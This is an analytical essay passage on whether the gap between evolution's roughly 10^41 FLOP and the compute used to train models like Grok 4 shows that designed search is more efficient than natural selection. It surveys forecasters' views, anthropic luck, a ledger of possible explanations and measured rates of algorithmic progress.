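| Evolution, in a crude form | Karpathy | 10^41 | 2 × 10^14 times as much |
| Something between evolution and a person's learning | Amodei | Between 10^24 and 10^41 | Anywhere between the other two |
| Learning within one lifetime | Byrnes and Pope | 10^24 | 1/500 as much |
| None | Sutton | None | No comparison |

Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution" because it gives a model a starting point for learning, as evolution does for animals. A zebra can run after its mother within minutes of birth, so evolution must have built in most of that ability. A network with random parameters has nothing built in, and a few rewards carry too little information to set billions of parameters. In an October 2025 essay, reprinted by MarketNews, he calls this the "cold start problem" and offers pretraining on internet documents as one possible solution. His comparison is limited to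 what pretraining does for a model. He insists that the process is imitation, which is why he compares the resulting models to ghosts instead of animals.

Patel objected that the genome is too small to record the strengths of a brain's connections, so evolution must have supplied a way of acquiring knowledge, whereas pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy partly agreed, but he thinks pretraining supplies both, because a network that learns to continue many kinds of patterns also develops circuits for learning from its input. He would like to remove much of the knowledge, which he thinks makes models rely too heavily on memory, and keep a "cognitive core" that can solve problems. Such a core would be closer than today's models to what evolution produced, though it would still have come from human text.

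Amodei places training between evolution and a person's learning, because a model has to acquire things that people get from both. A newborn's brain already has regions connected to particular senses and muscles, while a model starts with random numbers. This may be why a model needs trillions of words and a person does not. He places in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning. This is a sensible description of current language models, but it doesn't provide a number for adjusting the compute comparison, because nobody knows where between evolution and a person's learning a training run belongs.

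Byrnes argues instead that the genome is like the code that engineers write, a person's learning is like a training run, and an adult is like the trained model, so engineers take the place of evolution. He expects people to keep designing learning algorithms themselves. Automated search suits things that are complicated but quick to run, such as a program that recognises trucks in photographs, because the search can test millions of versions. But a learning algorithm rests on a few simple principles, and testing one version can take a supercomputer weeks, so people are better placed to design it.

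In Byrnes's analogy, evolution's 10^41 FLOP corresponds to the work of AI researchers, and a training run to a childhood. Grok 4 then looks inefficient, because its training used as much computation as a human brain does in 500 lifetimes. The researchers' work took far less computation than evolution did, but they did it with brains that evolution produced, so this comparison also leaves out what was inherited.

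Byrnes wrote this when GPT-3 was recent, and he doubted that the kind of learning such a model does internally would be enough for general intelligence. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games are some evidence against his view. Engineers designed the memory that the model relies on to learn from what it has just seen, but training produced much of the ability itself, so automated search seems able to find at least part of a learning algorithm.

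The AI researcher Quintin Pope also prefers the comparison with a lifetime. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he argues against a prediction that AI systems will suddenly become far more capable, as humans did. He starts from the point that evolution kept little of what animals learned. Suppose a brain makes two small adjustments a second. Over a generation of 20 years it makes about 1.2 billion, and most animals lose all of them when they die. Selection then changes the genome by one small step, and the next generation starts learning from the beginning.

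Humans escaped this by passing knowledge on through culture. Using rates assumed for illustration, Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives them, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply to Pope, calls this account of evolutionary history misleading. Some other animals also learn from their elders, as young songbirds learn the songs of adults, but no other species has accumulated nearly as much knowledge this way.

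Pope's argument helps explain the gap in computation. Each step of gradient descent starts from the parameters the previous step left, so a training run loses much less of what has been learned than evolution lost with each generation. The training text also consists of what human culture saved. Some of the gap therefore comes from the way animals reproduce, and from models being developed after people had found a way to pass on what they learned.

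Sutton rejects the whole set of comparisons. Squirrels do not go to school, he says, and nothing in nature gives an animal examples of the right action. He is now trying to build something closer to an animal. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his former student Javed have founded Oak Lab to make agents that learn continuously from their own experience instead of from people. Their target is a network of a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, the power a human brain uses. Success would show that a broadly capable system does not need human text. Its training compute could then be compared with evolution's without having to account for what human writers contributed, although people would still have designed the learning algorithm.

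## The argument from the gap, premise by premise

Anyone who uses the gap to show that AI developers search better than natural selection has to assume that help from people accounts for little of it. That is one of several assumptions in the argument, which runs:

1. Nervous systems did about 10^41 FLOP while natural selection was producing human intelligence.
2. Developers have trained models that match people on some demanding tasks with 10^23 to 10^27 FLOP.
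3. The two processes started from comparable points and made comparable things.
4. Designed, gradient-based search is therefore vastly more efficient than natural selection.
5. Evolution's computation is therefore no guide to what it takes to build intelligence without understanding it, and the complexity brake loses much of its force.

The 10^27 figure for 2026 is an assumption, but the gap is huge on any defensible estimate. Better numbers in steps 1 and 2 would therefore not settle the dispute, which is about the other three steps.

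### What different writers conclude

Training AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP, which by Cotra's estimate is less than animals' nervous systems together perform in one second. She argues that if training were only as efficient as natural selection, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and resembled jellyfish. But it beat nearly all human players. She adds that models had also made substantial progress on recognising objects and controlling movement, abilities that natural selection strongly favoured in animals, with vastly less computation than evolution used.

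She concludes from this that there is about a 90% probability that evolution's amount of computation, or less, would be enough to train a transformative model with 2020 architectures and algorithms. She thinks 25% doubt is defensible, rather than her 10%, but does not see how anyone could defend 50%. Part of her reasoning is that 10^41 FLOP was almost 20 orders of magnitude more than developers could afford. It would allow a model more than eight orders of magnitude larger than any then in existence, and few experts had considered what a training run of that size could do.

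This requires only that training be no less efficient than selection, so the large gap leaves room for error. Even if ten of the 14.3 orders of magnitude between evolution and Grok 4 were due to human help or to Grok 4 being inferior to what evolution produced, training would still have used about 20,000 times less computation than evolution. Step 4 is a much stronger claim, and AlphaStar is poor evidence for it. The comparison attributes all of evolution's computation to skills like AlphaStar's, although the same computation also produced flight, birdsong and the octopus.

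Cotra also mentions contrary evidence. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who advised her, briefly compared human technologies with their natural counterparts and found that the human versions usually took 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture and 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run. But manufacturing means making another copy of an existing design, while step 4 is about how much it takes to find the design.

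According to Ahuja and Schmidt, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn would cut the weight on the evolution hypothesis from Cotra's 10% to 3%, because evolutionary algorithms are inefficient. In effect, he accepts steps 4 and 5 for forecasting. In experiments, however, the inefficiency of evolution strategies has ranged from none to a factor of about 22,000. If natural selection is 14 orders of magnitude worse than training, most of the difference must therefore come from something else.

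Shulman and Bostrom are more cautious than either. They calculated that rerunning evolution might require computational savings of as many as 30 orders of magnitude, and they doubted that engineers could achieve enough. They had no basis for choosing between savings of 5, 10 and 25 orders of magnitude. They credit Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, with a more hopeful view. In 2008 he expected people to repeat evolution's progress in far less time and with less computation, though he agreed that matching all of evolution's computation was far out of reach.

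### Computation spent in different ways

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, thinks the two totals should not be compared. In an imaginary dialogue in the essay, somebody adds up the operations in all the brains that existed before modern humans, gets about 10^43, and concludes that AI is a long way off. Yudkowsky answers that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy too differently for one figure to predict the other. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing the totals looks reasonable only because people know so little about how either one uses it.

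This is a strong objection to using 10^41 as a forecast, but a weaker one to comparing two processes that have already happened. Although a horse and a car use energy in completely different ways, we can still measure which uses less to carry the same load along the same road. The comparison fails only if the loads differ, which is the problem with step 3.

A second argument in the essay affects step 1. A chip can do a billion operations in a row in one second, while a typical neuron fires at most about 200 times. Brains make up for this by running huge numbers of neurons in parallel. A fast computer can imitate 1,000 slow units by taking them in turn, but 1,000 slow units often can't replace one fast computer, because many calculations need the result of the previous step. Reproducing a brain's activity may therefore take far more FLOP than doing the brain's job. Yudkowsky is confident that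 someone who knew enough could build a mind as capable as a human's with fewer FLOP/s than the brain puts to use. If he is right, part of the gap comes from the limits of neurons as hardware and would exist however the two searches worked. Nobody has estimated how large that part is.

### The brain designs evolution tried

Ahuja and Schmidt report an objection from Jennifer Lin that a rerun of evolution would need, besides an environment and bodies, a range of possible brain designs as wide as the one evolution explored. Lin thinks that range is much wider than anything AI researchers have tried. Signals in a brain run backwards as well as forwards, its state changes by more complicated rules, and its wiring changes during life, whereas engineers usually fix the layout of an artificial network before training. She suggests estimating the number of possible designs and then the compute needed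 to search them by various methods, using a search that tries every design as the upper limit.

That limit is too high to be useful. A genome with 3 × 10^9 positions, each holding one of four bases, has about 10^1,800,000,000 possible versions. Lin's point also doesn't change evolution's total, because 10^41 already includes the activity of all the animals whose brain designs led nowhere.

Her objection matters more for the AI side, because people chose the designs and gradient descent only set the parameters. The corrections for this earlier search remove between 1 and 3.3 orders of magnitude from the gap. They assume that researchers have already found a design that can do what a human brain does. Lin can imagine that transformative AI will need a more efficient approach than *deep learning*, the training of networks with many layers, and that the breakthroughs could take well over 30 years.

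### Whether Earth was lucky

The 10^41 FLOP figure also comes from a single success, and people could only have found themselves on a planet where evolution succeeded. Philosophers call this an *observation selection effect*.

Whether people can learn anything from their own existence in such a case is disputed. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. Someone who knows this finds that she is in room 7.

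Under the *self-sampling assumption*, she should reason as if she were a random member of whichever group exists. Everyone has a room number of 10 or below after heads, but only 1% do after tails, so heads is 100 times as likely as tails. The *self-indication assumption* adds that her existence is evidence for the larger group. This favours tails by 100 to 1, which cancels the evidence from her room number and makes the odds even.

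Under the self-indication assumption, our existence is very strong evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be far more observers like us. But by the same reasoning, anyone who gives even the slightest probability to a universe with infinitely many such observers must become certain that we live in one. Many people would reject the assumption for that reason. Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence alone doesn't show whether intelligence evolves easily, so its supporters have to look at the details of how life evolved.

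Similar abilities have often evolved separately. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system, yet octopuses developed memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves. Without training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. So getting from a simple nervous system to this level probably didn't take extreme luck. Shulman and Bostrom warn that the shared ancestor may already have been lucky, since nervous systems like these evolved only once. The brains of octopuses and crows may also work in ways that could never lead to human intelligence.

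Timing provides more evidence. Suppose intelligence depends on several *hard steps*, each of which would take longer on average than a planet stays habitable. The economist Robin Hanson compares them to locks that people have an hour to open by trial and error. If we hear only from people who open every lock in time, the hard locks will all seem to have taken about equally long, even if one would normally take a million years. The time left at the end will also be about as long as one hard lock took.

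Earth has roughly a billion habitable years left, so the hard steps were probably about a billion years apart, and there cannot have been many of them. If there were seven, only 21% of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did. The six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees very probably included at most one hard step.

Ege Erdil has tried to express this luck as an amount of computation. Ahuja and Schmidt report that he used a model of Hanson's in which one planet in 10^20 produces a civilisation that expands into space, after about six hard steps (plausibly 3 to 12). He combined it with a point from the AI researcher John Schulman (not Carl Shulman) that running many separate searches and picking the best result is much less useful than running one search for longer.

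The arithmetic can be reconstructed roughly. The chance of completing *n* hard steps grows with the *n*th power of the time available, as long as the chance is small. With six steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64, while doubling the number of planets only doubles it. To turn a chance of one in 10^20 into a likely success, a planet would need 10^(20/*n*) times as long:

| Hard steps | Extra time needed | Orders of magnitude added to evolution's computation |
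|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 million times as long | 6.7 |
| 6 | 2,000 times as long | 3.3 |
| 12 | 50 times as long | 1.7 |

Erdil concludes that luck adds at most six orders of magnitude. He also argues that every ability that matters developed in the last 10 million years. If so, luck adds nothing, because Hanson's model puts the last hard step about 300 million years ago.

Luck affects the argument in two opposite ways. If evolution typically needs 10^47 FLOP to produce intelligence instead of 10^41, the gap for Grok 4 grows from 14.3 to 20.3 orders of magnitude, which makes training look even more efficient. But an engineer who faithfully reran evolution with 10^41 FLOP would then almost always fail. Evolution would be weaker evidence that a search without understanding can produce intelligence at all, and Cotra's 90% would hold only if engineers could reduce the compute needed by more than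 this millionfold increase.

### A ledger for the gap

Four differences between evolution and training could explain the gap. The table gives the range the evidence allows for each on its own, compared with the 14.3 orders of magnitude between evolution and Grok 4. Unlike the other rows, luck, in the last row, would add to what has to be explained.

| Possible explanation | Orders of magnitude | Source of the range |
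|---|---|---|
| Computation spent on living and not on the search for intelligence | 5 to 25 | Shulman and Bostrom's examples of possible savings |
| More information from each training step | 0 to 9.5 | Theory; in experiments the figure is between less than −1.3 and 4.3 |
| Inheritance from people | 0 to 14.3 | From ignoring the writers' brains to counting the evolution that produced them |
| A lesser product | 0 to 11 | Cotra's estimates for a transformative model |
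| Luck on Earth | Adds 0 to 6 | Erdil |

Nobody has measured the examples that make up the first range. Counting only the species ancestral to humans, and assuming they had a billion members at a time, would account for 12 orders of magnitude, though some of the other animals' computation did contribute.

For the lesser product, the range comes from estimating how much more training a complete product would take. Cotra's median estimates run from 10^27 FLOP, if training resembles one person's upbringing, to 10^38 FLOP, if a model has to practise tasks that last about a year. The higher estimate is 11.3 orders of magnitude more than Grok 4's training. Her estimates assume the algorithms of 2020, and better algorithms since then may have reduced the top of the range to about eight orders of magnitude.

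The entries can't simply be added. Their upper ends come to about 60 orders of magnitude, four times the size of the gap, because the savings overlap. The house-price network shows how. Suppose each method can start either from random parameters or from parameters that somebody has already tuned:

| Start | Selection (FLOP) | Gradient descent (FLOP) | Selection's cost relative to gradient descent |
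|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.6 billion | 36 million | 100 times |
| Already tuned | 12 million | 3.6 million | 3.3 times |

Switching from selection to gradient descent saves a factor of 100 from a random start, and giving selection a tuned start saves a factor of 300. Making both changes saves a factor of only 1,000, rather than the product of 30,000, because gradients save only a factor of about 3 when the start is already tuned. The experiments on real networks show something similar, since evolution strategies compared far better with gradient descent when tuning pretrained language models than when training one from scratch.

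The four explanations also have different consequences for step 4. The first two are real differences in efficiency, although the first would apply to any well-designed search, with or without gradients. The other two, inheritance and a lesser product, are not differences in efficiency, because they mean the training run's task was easier. Separating the two kinds would require a broadly capable model that learned without human examples, and none exists. Language models learned from human text, and AlphaGo Zero can only play Go.

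Designed search is very likely more efficient than natural selection, because the first explanation must account for some of the gap. But nobody can say how many of the 14.3 orders of magnitude come from efficiency, and gradients alone explain at most about two-thirds of them.

### Understanding and diminishing returns

Step 5 is about only the first of the complexity brake's two claims, which are that building AI requires a deep understanding of cognition and that returns diminish.

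Even there, the figure for evolution matters only to someone who argues that searching without understanding must always take 10^41 FLOP. At Grok 4's price per operation, that would cost about 10^23 dollars, or roughly a billion years of the world's current economic output. If no cheaper search existed, engineers would need understanding. But cheaper searches do exist for the abilities that current models have. xAI trained Grok 4 for about $490 million without a scientific theory of cognition, which shows that a company can afford a search that produces Grok 4's abilities without such a theory, whatever evolution's total was.

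The question is still open for other abilities. If they require 10^38 FLOP, Cotra's highest estimate apart from the evolution hypothesis, training would still cost a million years of world output at the same price per FLOP. Developers would then need much better algorithms, and understanding might be the only way to find them.

Yudkowsky describes this as a trade-off in which people need less computation to build AI as they learn more about cognition and computer science. If he is right, slow progress in understanding would increase the computation developers need but wouldn't rule out AI. He adds that nobody knows how much computation a given amount of knowledge saves.

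The gap is not evidence for or against the second claim, that returns diminish, because it is a single ratio between two totals. Judging whether the next improvement will be harder than the last requires measurements over time.

### How fast algorithms have improved

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by comparing how much computation methods from different years need to reach the same performance. In a passage reprinted by Astral Codex Ten, Cotra based her rate of algorithmic progress mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained image-recognition networks published between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because many researchers had worked directly on this narrow test.

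| Measurement or assumption | Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to halve the computation | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving mixed integer programs, a kind of optimisation problem, 1996–2017 | 1.9 times | 13 months | 46 times |
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | 16 months | 23 times |
| Cotra's assumption in 2020 | 1.3 times | 32 months | 5 times |
| Epoch AI's figure for recent AI, as Alexander reports it | 3 times | 8 months | 730 times |

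The last row is evidence against the prediction that the complexity brake would be holding AI back by now. Efficiency improved much faster than Cotra expected, even without a theory of the brain. Some of the improvement may have come from better training data, as Epoch AI suspects, and that part would be a gain in what models inherit.

But efficiency can improve at a steady rate even as improvements get harder to find. Suppose efficiency triples every year while developers also triple the computation they use for experiments, as the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Each tripling of efficiency then takes three times as much computation for experiments as the one before. In that case returns are diminishing, but growth in spending hides it, as it did with Moore's law.

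Ahuja and Schmidt cite a related argument from Carl Shulman and others that software progress depends mostly on the available hardware, because researchers find the best algorithms for a given amount of computation fairly quickly. If so, hardware is the main limit on progress, rather than a lack of insight, and progress would slow once developers could no longer expand their computing power. Alexander sees another sign of diminishing returns in the measured rate of progress, which varies about tenfold with the task and is slower on tasks like AlexNet's, where researchers have already found the easy improvements.

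### Cotra's forecast six years later

Cotra's forecast is another kind of evidence, because it depended on the assumption that more computation and gradually better algorithms would be enough. According to Scott Alexander's summary in *Biological Anchors* (2022), she gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040.

In his 2026 review, Alexander judges that Cotra's method held up well but her date did not. He relies on a 2025 analysis by John Crox, who checked a later version of the model against Epoch AI's data. Cotra had expected *effective compute*, the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold a year, because computation grew 3.6-fold and efficiency threefold. Over six years, the measured rate multiplies effective compute by 1.5 million, compared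 with about 2,000 at the rate she expected. Most of the error came from her estimate of algorithmic progress, which she said was the part of the model she had spent the least time on. With the measured rates, the later version of the model puts human-level AI at 2030.

Transformative AI has not arrived, so this compares one forecast with others. Alexander calls her date implausible because most forecasters now expect human-level AI sooner, but they could be wrong too. He also admits that the method may have been lucky.

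Yudkowsky thought progress depends on new paradigms, such as the Transformer, which Cotra's model could not represent. He expected these would probably bring AI sooner than the model implied. Alexander thinks no such shift has occurred since 2020. But in 2024, AI models began to reason at length before answering, which made them much more capable without a matching increase in training compute, the quantity Cotra was extrapolating. Alexander considers this a bend in the trend, too small to matter over the twelve orders of magnitude that Cotra's model covers. His case is stronger because long reasoning requires extra compute for every answer, which limits how far developers can push it. But a model that leaves out a major source of recent progress could give a plausible date partly by chance.

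Nothing in this record tests the figure of 10^41. Alexander notes that Cotra's highest and lowest estimates roughly cancel out, so keeping only the middle one, for a brain-sized model that has to plan over hours or days, barely changes the date.
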